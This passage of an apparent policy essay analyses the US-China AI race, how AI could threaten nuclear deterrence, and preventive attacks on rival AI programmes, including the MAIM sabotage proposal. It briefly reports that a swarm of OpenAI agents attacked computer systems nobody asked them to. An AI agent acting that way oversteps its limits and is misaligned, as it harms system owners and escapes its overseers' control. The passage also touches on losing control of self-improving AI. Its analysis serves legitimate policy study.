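In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Trump said in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". Vice President J. D. Vance has worried that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Arbel and Tokson quote Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

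These statements sound alike but rest on different expectations. Several of Biden's officials came to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that the world "runs on the American technology stack", an ambition that an exporter of cars or aircraft could share. Hegseth was talking about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. A foreign government reading the word "dominance" in an American document would struggle to tell which of these it meant.

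Amodei believes that both racing and losing are dangerous. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, argued that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two possible futures for 2028, one in which the United States has a large lead and one in which China is level with it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questioned several of the paper's assumptions, including that the contest would be decided within about two years.

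By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

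But his plan limits how much democracies can slow down. In passages quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei says American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and could let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The American pace therefore depends on an estimate of the Chinese one, even in a plan for restraint. If that estimate is too high, the United States will go faster than Amodei's own reasoning requires.

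Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models becomes military domination. A country still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to field a fleet of drones, and China is strong in several of these. This is a good objection if the lead is a few months on some benchmark, but a weaker one if AI can also rapidly improve factories and weapons, as Amodei expects.

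Chinese military writers also expect a great deal from AI. They describe warfare as moving from "mechanised" to "informatised" and then to "intelligentised", with AI eventually involved in everything from planning to killing. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological generation gap. General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Chinese military's science and technology commission, warned that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. Chen Hanghui, a scholar at an army college, imagined a battlefield "singularity", after which human minds could no longer keep up with the fighting. In October 2022 Xi told the Party Congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

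So Chinese officers, like Hegseth, think that an army that falls behind in AI may lose its next war. That fear is enough to drive an arms race, but it is different from expecting one breakthrough to put a single country permanently in charge.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The public evidence suggests that building AGI is not a priority for China's government. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which Transformer thinks a serious national AGI effort would require. Its top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, neither of which had a winner. Brookings' *China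 is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing along "other axes of progress", which Transformer lists as efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously racing, at least in public. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rendall and colleagues cite his work and Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote.

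Several of the individual arguments are also weaker than they look. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba pledged about $53 billion for AI and cloud computing over three years in February 2025, and that September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. American firms still spend far more, but some large Chinese firms are clearly pursuing superintelligence too.

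It is also hard to distinguish a country that does not want to race from one that can't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China's modest approach may partly result from the American controls. The trade in smuggled and rented chips suggests that Chinese companies would use much more computing power if they could get it.

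Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That was a good argument in 2025, but China's draft controls and the American rule on rented chips are steps in that direction.

Some Chinese companies appear to be racing, and the Chinese government appears to want to lead in AI, but nobody has produced good public evidence of a national drive for superintelligence. A secret programme could exist without leaving such evidence, but that possibility doesn't show that one exists. American officials who assert that there is one should have to offer evidence beyond China's ambition and talent.

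### Who benefits from the race story?

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Seven years later, although no evidence of the Chinese project had emerged, a congressional commission recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

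Many other companies have used the same argument. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a personal data scandal at his company, he warned that restricting American firms would let Chinese ones get ahead. Opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large military contracts. Samm Sacks calls it an "open secret" in Washington that anything can get done if it has the word "China" attached.

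Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling them there. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian has pointed out, and Nvidia sells chips. Because belief in a race can support either policy, it can't explain which one a government chooses. Lobbying and personal access to the president probably explain the H200 decision better than any estimate of Chinese capabilities.

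People with an interest in a warning can still be right. The US Air Force had an interest in claiming there was a missile gap, which did not exist, but British shipbuilders before 1914 would also have had an interest in warning about the German navy, which was real. Some people who warn about China have also recommended measures that cost American companies money, as the export controls of October 2022 did.

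Arbel and Tokson offer a different argument against describing AI as a race. They object that AI has no finish line, and they argue that knowledge about it spreads so easily that a leader's advances also help its rivals. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, which it says they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A country that speeds up to outpace its rival may therefore speed up the rival too. A leader can keep its secrets longer where success depends on factories and tacit skill, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines.

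If Arbel and Tokson are right that the race has no finish line, the only way to win permanently is to use a temporary lead to cripple the other side. An AI that could improve itself might change how long a lead lasts. But the lack of a finish line does little to slow the competition if governments think there is one. Arbel and Tokson concede this when they warn that talk of a race may create one, because each side treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

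### Why each side assumes the worst

Kot argues that low distinguishability gives a state a reason to prepare for the worst even without lobbying, which is a reply to the idea that the race is simply manufactured. Kot adds that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology, because a company's work is harder to judge from outside if the state can give the company orders or if civilian and military industries are closely integrated.

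From the 1990s the United States generally approved exports of dual-use technology to China for civilian buyers and refused those that would significantly help its military. This required telling civilian buyers from military ones. Under Xi, China has pushed companies, universities and the military to share technology, a policy called military-civil fusion. As American officials lost confidence that they could tell the buyers apart, they moved towards restricting advanced technology for the whole country, which led to the export rules of October 2022.

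The explanation fits the chip controls well, though Kot warns against generalising from a single case. The ambiguity may also be partly a result of fear, because officials who already feared China's rise may have become less willing to believe that any Chinese buyer was civilian. Nor does low distinguishability explain why the United States approved the H200 sales. By December 2025, Chinese companies were no easier to distinguish from the Chinese military than before, but the White House had become more interested in selling chips.

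Kot applies the idea to American views of China, but it also works in the other direction. When Amodei published his essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. This may have been only rhetoric, but Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher, gave a reason to take the post seriously: once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". American AI companies supply the Pentagon, and their former executives advise the president. The president also helped the head of Nvidia get his job back. An analyst in Beijing could conclude from this that the line between state and business is no clearer in the United States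 than in China.

### How much is reaction, and is the belief shared?

If China had made no progress in military power or AI since 2014, the chip controls and the rule on rented chips would have had no purpose, and the Third Offset would have been a much smaller effort aimed at Russia. The Action Plan's deregulation would probably have gone ahead under another slogan. If the United States had made no progress instead, China would still have wanted AI for its factories and its ageing population. But DeepSeek would have had no o1 to follow, and China would have had much less reason to restrict mineral exports or spend so heavily on making its own advanced chips.

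The United States and China react to each other most strongly over chips, where each government can point to a specific act by the other. They also react to each other in military AI, but less directly, as the Americans have mostly been responding to Chinese ships and missiles. Commerce and domestic politics explain most of what the US government has done about AI regulation at home, and have sometimes pushed chip policy in the opposite direction from the rivalry.

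Both governments believe AI will matter enormously to wealth and military power and that falling behind would be dangerous. A stronger belief, that the first country to reach superintelligence will permanently dominate the others, is common among American AI companies and was influential under Biden. Trump's advisers have disagreed about it, and there is little public evidence that China's leaders hold it.

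That makes the situation less dangerous than one in which both sides expect a single winner. But for a preventive attack, only the state that is falling behind needs to believe that its rival's lead would be intolerable. China is behind, and its leaders could reach that conclusion without believing in superintelligence, simply by believing what American officials say about dominance.

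## Could AI give one side a decisive advantage?

The usual argument that AGI would let one state dominate the rest is that AGI would automate most work, the economy and technology of the state that controls it would pull far ahead, and that lead would become military superiority. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument and questions it. The last step is doubtful if the rival has nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

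In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares a contest between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger side can usually win. He compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may bid more because it cares more about the outcome. A state with far better AI could avoid this competition in risk only if it could destroy its rival's nuclear forces, shoot down whatever they launched, or block the order to launch.

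### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how AI software could combine faint clues from sonar, from instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from radar satellites that look for a submarine's wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the satellites found. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also suggests satellites that send pulses of light into the sea, which could detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear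 weather.

A navy that fears such a network can jam or sabotage the sensors, play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its submarines near home, as Russia and China mostly do already. It would also have time to prepare, because its rival would need years to build the satellites and drones and would struggle to hide them.

The attacker has to find every submarine at about the same moment, because a single survivor can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each. If those chances are independent, it finds all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one escapes. But this calculation overstates the defender's chances if a single breakthrough exposes all the submarines in the same way, because the attacker would then tend to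 find either all of them or none.

For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and Moscow was slow to adapt. The Soviet Union had other nuclear forces, so trailing the submarines never gave the United States a disarming first strike, but it shows that a state's missile submarines can remain vulnerable for years.

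Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software. AI could help even without locating each truck exactly, because in most published models the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

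Crews can protect mobile launchers cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks and driving faster between hiding places. But a government will do these things only if it sees the need, and a rival may leave no visible trace when it improves its software for reading images it already collects. An attacker is therefore more likely to get ahead unnoticed in finding launchers than in finding submarines.

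The 2026 war between the United States and Iran suggests how hard it can be to find hidden weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that American forces, using AI to track and sort targets, struck more than 10,000 of them in four weeks. Iran still had hidden missiles and drones, and the fighting turned into a months-long hunt in which Iranian crews tried to fire before American drones found them. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have only minutes or hours to find and destroy its weapons.

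Fixed silos are easy to find, and concrete protects them less than it used to. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors were undoing the traditional ways of protecting nuclear forces. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At 90 per cent, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. Firing two at each would leave about two, if the failures were independent. The owner could still launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, but a force that depends on doing so is much more dangerous in a false alarm.

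Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected, in the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for doubting the survival of America's own missile submarines. The objection does not affect most of Lieber and Press's argument, because they expected the strongest countries to keep survivable forces and weaker countries, with smaller arsenals, to struggle to do so.

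### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A missile defence that could stop a full Russian attack would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them all in less than half an hour. AI could help predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys. But decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and a rival can conceal what its decoys look like or stage misleading tests to corrupt the AI's training data. Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

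Pimpale thinks AI could change the relative prices of missiles and interceptors. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If a large AI lead cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense. But that would require a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal before the attacker added decoys.

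Even the tenfold cut looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At two space-launch companies he examined, research and office costs made up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale argues that this is possible because a device that helps satellites orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He may be right about such components, but fuel and metal will not get cheaper in the same way.

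A perfect missile shield would also leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that an attacker could smuggle small devices into the country in advance or release underwater drones near its ports. Smuggling is plausible, since Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

Golden Dome, the national missile defence plan that President Trump announced in January 2025, has already alarmed America's rivals. A missile shield that could not stop a full attack may still stop a weakened one. Suppose China could fire 300 missiles at the United States and the shield could stop 30. The shield would hardly matter if China fired them all, but it could stop every remaining missile if an American first strike had already destroyed 270. Chinese planners therefore have to consider the shield together with America's ability to strike first, whatever the United States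 intends the shield for.

In a joint statement in May 2025, Xi and Putin called Golden Dome deeply destabilising and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia had by then spent years developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Fearon attributes this partly to earlier American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. China was already enlarging its arsenal, for reasons that Perry World House (2026) considers uncertain. Golden Dome gives both governments a reason to continue these programmes, although it did not cause them. No treaty has limited American and Russian strategic forces since New START expired in February 2026.

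Rivals might also respond by automating retaliation, a possibility raised in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. A defence meant to protect Americans could therefore increase the risk that a computer error in North Korea leads to a nuclear attack on them.

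### Hacking the chain of command

A state that could neither find its rival's weapons nor shoot them down might still try to stop the order to use them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. AI could help an attacker find flaws in the software that connects them, blind the warning sensors and delay the order to retaliate. The delay would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered.

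Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly. That helps, although the Stuxnet malware reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. States also use backup networks with different software, and some have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. An attacker can't test its malware on the real system without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

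Winter-Levy thinks that what matters most on every route is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt.

| Route | Main countermeasures | Who is likely to be faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Decoys, jamming, protected home waters | The defender, because sensor networks take years to build and are hard to hide |
| Finding mobile launchers | Netting, dummies, faster movement | The attacker at first, if better image analysis stays secret |
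| Missile defence | Decoys, more missiles, other means of delivery | The defender, because interceptors take years to build and are hard to hide |
| Hacking nuclear command | Isolated networks, backups, standing orders | The attacker until someone finds the flaw, then the defender |

### What could a superintelligence not do?

Fearon's main argument is that a disarming strike requires thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse it. An attacker could run simulations, but they would depend on guesses about the rival's forces, and the attacker couldn't check the forecast. Lalwani imagines a president who is told that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and who must still decide whether to believe it.

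Defenders can also exploit chance. Fearon describes a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private, a choice no AI could predict before the order went out. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place in the same way, though the attacker might still see the launcher arrive.

Edward Geist of RAND disputes the idea that enough sensors would make everything visible. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* in an article of the same name, explains his two reasons. One is that some of the data will be wrong, including some planted by the rival. Deciding what to discount requires a theory of how the rival is cheating, which more data of the same doubtful quality can't provide.

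The other reason is that the computing needed to combine reports can grow much faster than the number of reports. If each of forty trucks may be a launcher or a dummy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and ten more trucks multiply that by about a thousand. A computer can ignore most of these combinations if it can judge each truck separately, but it may have to work through far more of them if what it learns about one truck changes the meaning of clues about the others.

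Lin points out that Geist's result applies to the worst case. Typical cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing than an exact one. An approximate answer would be good enough for most military purposes, but a disarming strike needs a nearly complete one, and the rival will try to make the problem as hard as possible. Winter-Levy also thinks the technical problems are very hard, but he is not sure he would go as far as Geist, who argues that even an extremely advanced AI may be unable to solve some of them.

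AI can help a military hide its own forces as well as find an enemy's. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine, and software could insert false images into a satellite feed. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, singles out "fog-of-war machines", AI systems built to confuse an enemy, as one of the book's most inventive ideas. Lin adds that defenders can test countermeasures against their own forces, whose weaknesses they know, while attackers have to guess.

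People worked out all these limits, and a superintelligence might get round them in a way no person has thought of. Fearon replies that if we allow it any power consistent with physics, we can't discuss policy at all. Racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a fair complaint about arguments that assume such powers, but it doesn't show that the powers are impossible.

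Some of the limits are much firmer than others. No amount of intelligence can predict a truly random choice. Building factories and launching rockets take time, although AI may shorten it. But today's scientists may be wrong about whether a submarine leaves a trace that existing sensors could pick up. A superintelligence would be most dangerous to nuclear deterrence if it could find the rival's weapons in data that the attacker already had, because the attacker would then not need to build anything, leaving little for the rival to notice.

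### Codebreaking, hacking and war on land

Even if AI doesn't let one side disarm a nuclear power, it could give that side a large advantage in espionage, cyber attack or conventional war. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to codes based on different mathematics. Such codes already exist because governments and companies have been preparing for quantum computers. The two companies saw no immediate threat to the public but moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

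For a time, then, two American companies and the US government knew of weaknesses that other governments may not have known about. The military value of this knowledge depends on which codes are affected, and the companies have not named them. Orders to nuclear forces need not be at risk. Fearon recommends protecting them with printed tables of random codes as well as encryption, and no mathematical discovery can break a random code that is used only once.

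The announcement could affect rivals' behaviour as much as the discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American government notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. A Chinese planner who read both would learn that the Americans had found something important, but not what it was, and would be wise to assume the worst.

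In ordinary computer security, AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic let more than 40 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview before its full release to find and fix flaws in important software (Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter*, 2026). In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and described a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that had built up over years (beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026; Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

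Attackers gain most where flaws can be found quickly but repairs are slow, as they often are in hospitals and waterworks. A state with the better AI model can repair its own systems first and not disclose the flaws it finds in its rival's systems. Fearon thinks such a one-sided lead could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while. If the two sides are about equal, he expects cyber weapons to make war slightly less likely, because commanders who can't trust their own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation.

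He guesses that AI will favour the defender on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. Drones have helped Ukraine hold up Russian advances. But they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so the first side to master a technology may gain territory even if the technology favours defence once both sides have it. Even if he is right about land, it is unclear which side AI would favour in a war over Taiwan. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and better targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of a war.

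AI Frontiers describes a widespread belief that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first in every kind of conventional war, and compares it to the faith in railways and fast-firing artillery before 1914. The comparison is good if Fearon is right about land warfare.

### How long would a lead last?

The lead in publicly available models is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published that October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber security.

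Governments may care more about unreleased models, such as those that found the cryptographic flaws, and the gap in those models is unknown. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American companies have begun sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, which might widen the gap.

A lead is useful only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. Three months might be enough to search a rival's networks for flaws or re-examine stored satellite images, but it is far too short to put thousands of interceptors into orbit. Perry World House expects armed forces to take years to absorb new AI capabilities because they have to change their training, doctrine and routines. By then, a rival three months behind would have had equally good models for a long time.

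A given lead in time confers a larger advantage when progress is faster. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a side with a three-month lead is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If AI starts to improve itself and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes that side eight times as capable. The side behind would still reach the leader's present level three months later, unless the leader used its advantage to prevent that.

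### Good enough to be dangerous

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether a first strike has to be perfect to be worth making. Most academic theorists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the rest would mean little. The US government has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that it should be able to limit the damage. AI is much more likely to improve a partial first strike than to make a perfect one possible, so its effect depends heavily on which view leaders hold.

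A state that fears a partial first strike can protect itself in ways that create other dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and letting junior officers fire without orders guards against a strike on the leadership but makes an unauthorised launch easier. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. By the same reasoning, widely publicised claims that AI will soon expose every submarine could push a nervous government towards automation, even if the claims are false.

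Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike because of better AI, since few political aims would be worth the risk. But he concedes that reciprocal fear could still lead to one in an intense crisis or at the start of a war, and that the temptation to strike first makes this more likely. Suppose a state would lose 45 cities if it struck first, 48 if both sides struck at once and 50 if its rival struck first. Striking first saves very little, so the state should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 96 per cent. If AI let each side destroy most of the other's weapons, and the losses became 5, 20 and 50 cities, that threshold would fall to 14 per cent.

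## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A state that fears a rival's AI has options far short of a nuclear first strike. It can steal the rival's models, corrupt the software that trains them, cut the power to its data centres, or bomb the data centres. These preventive attacks would be most tempting to a government that thinks it can keep the conflict limited.

### What pushes a government towards attacking

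Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treat the decision to attack as a political problem and ask what would follow if rapid progress towards AGI continued. RAND later published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the study's framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

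Suppose a government counts life under a dominant rival as a loss of 100, and sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival's AI programme will lead to that. An attack would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by 15. But it would also carry a 10 per cent risk of starting a war, which the government counts as a loss of 200. That adds an expected loss of 20, so the government waits. A change in any one of these numbers can reverse its decision.

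| Variable | Pressure to attack rises when | A change that tips the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | It looks large, fast and lasting | The chance of dominance is 60%, so the attack is worth 30 |
| Effectiveness | An attack would stop the programme, not just slow it | The attack removes the whole risk, so it is worth 30 |
| Cost | Escalation looks unlikely | The risk of war is 5%, so the attack costs 10 |
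| Inevitability | Leaders expect to fight the rival or submit to it eventually | The same war is 50% likely anyway, so the attack costs 10 |

The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever gets it first to keep the lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Clark notes, a state that is behind can expect time to catch up.

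Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Although the state without AGI has more to fear, it would have to go to war based on a forecast, whereas the leader already knows what its AGI can do. The leader is also stronger, so it should fear retaliation less, and it will lose its advantage if the rival catches up.

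A monopoly is not enough by itself to make a state attack, though. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, but President Truman did not do so.

Some people in Washington are already considering when the leading state might attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might act to prevent China from getting AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to study. CNAS is a think tank and its recommendation is not government policy, but Chinese planners trying to judge whether the United States would attack will read it.

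### The Manhattan trap

The usual case for an American crash programme assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that rival governments understand this and will act to protect their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rational rival would do about the American project.

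The belief that the winner of an AI race will be able to disarm everyone else makes racing attractive, but it also makes racing likely to provoke an attack. A nuclear-armed rival that shares the belief should see an American project as a threat to its existence. It can't wait for the project to succeed, because if that belief is right, nothing will deter the United States afterward. So it has a reason to attack first, probably with cyber or conventional weapons, in the hope that the United States won't answer a limited attack with a nuclear one.

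Better security does not solve the racer's problem. If it stops foreign spies from stealing the research, it protects the lead but takes away the rival's main alternative to force. Moving everything to a few guarded sites also makes the project easier to bomb.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. First, the rival might not have grasped what superintelligence means. They dismiss this case because if China has not understood the stakes, it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either. Second, the racer might keep its progress secret, which they consider unrealistic for a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff. Third, a rival that thinks it can win the race itself may hold off, but only because the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

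That dismissal is too quick, because it assumes that American leaders know what Chinese leaders believe and that rivalry with China is the only reason to build superintelligence. The belief in a decisive advantage spread among American officials and companies without good evidence that China's government shared it. The trap fully describes only one of the four possible combinations of belief.

| | China expects a decisive advantage | China does not |
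|---|---|---|
| **The US expects a decisive advantage** | Both have a reason to race, and whichever falls behind has a reason to attack | The US can race without provoking an attack, as long as China's view does not change |
| **The US does not** | Ordinary American business may look to China like a bid for dominance | No reason for a preventive attack |

The public evidence for 2026 best fits the top right cell. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. If that is right, American racing is much less likely to provoke an attack today than the trap implies.

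But racing can convince the rival that the winner will dominate. People who want public money for a crash programme have to make that argument publicly, so China hears it too. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei, who has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that becomes convinced only when its rival seems months from success has less time to negotiate or catch up and may go straight to harsher measures.

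The bottom left cell gets less attention than it should. An American government that thought of AI as a commercial product would see no reason for anyone to attack it, so the government might mistake sabotage of a data centre for the start of a much larger war.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed in March 2025 that states could turn this danger into a form of deterrence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If any state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, and since every state can expect this, none should try. They thought this already described the leading AI powers' position, because wrecking a project is much easier than building one.

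The sabotage would escalate in steps, so that the target had a chance to back down before each one:

1. Spies watch the rival's project.
2. Agents or hackers covertly degrade its training runs, the long computations that produce a model.
3. Cyberattacks disable its data centres openly.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

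In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) favour setting the threshold for attack at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. They think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and also a likely way for everyone to lose control of the result. They want governments to discuss thresholds, open their AI projects to inspection and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. In their view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only has to work for some years, until states can replace it with a more verifiable arrangement.

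MAIM's mechanism is almost the reverse of mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Nuclear deterrence relied on weapons that could survive an attack, but MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and the attack comes before the danger has fully appeared. Mazarr objects that this bases peace on a standing threat to attack first, whereas nuclear peace depended on making such attacks pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to share the assumptions of nuclear deterrence. They argue that superintelligence itself creates the temptation to sabotage, and that MAIM only brings some order to that temptation.

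### Would the threat work?

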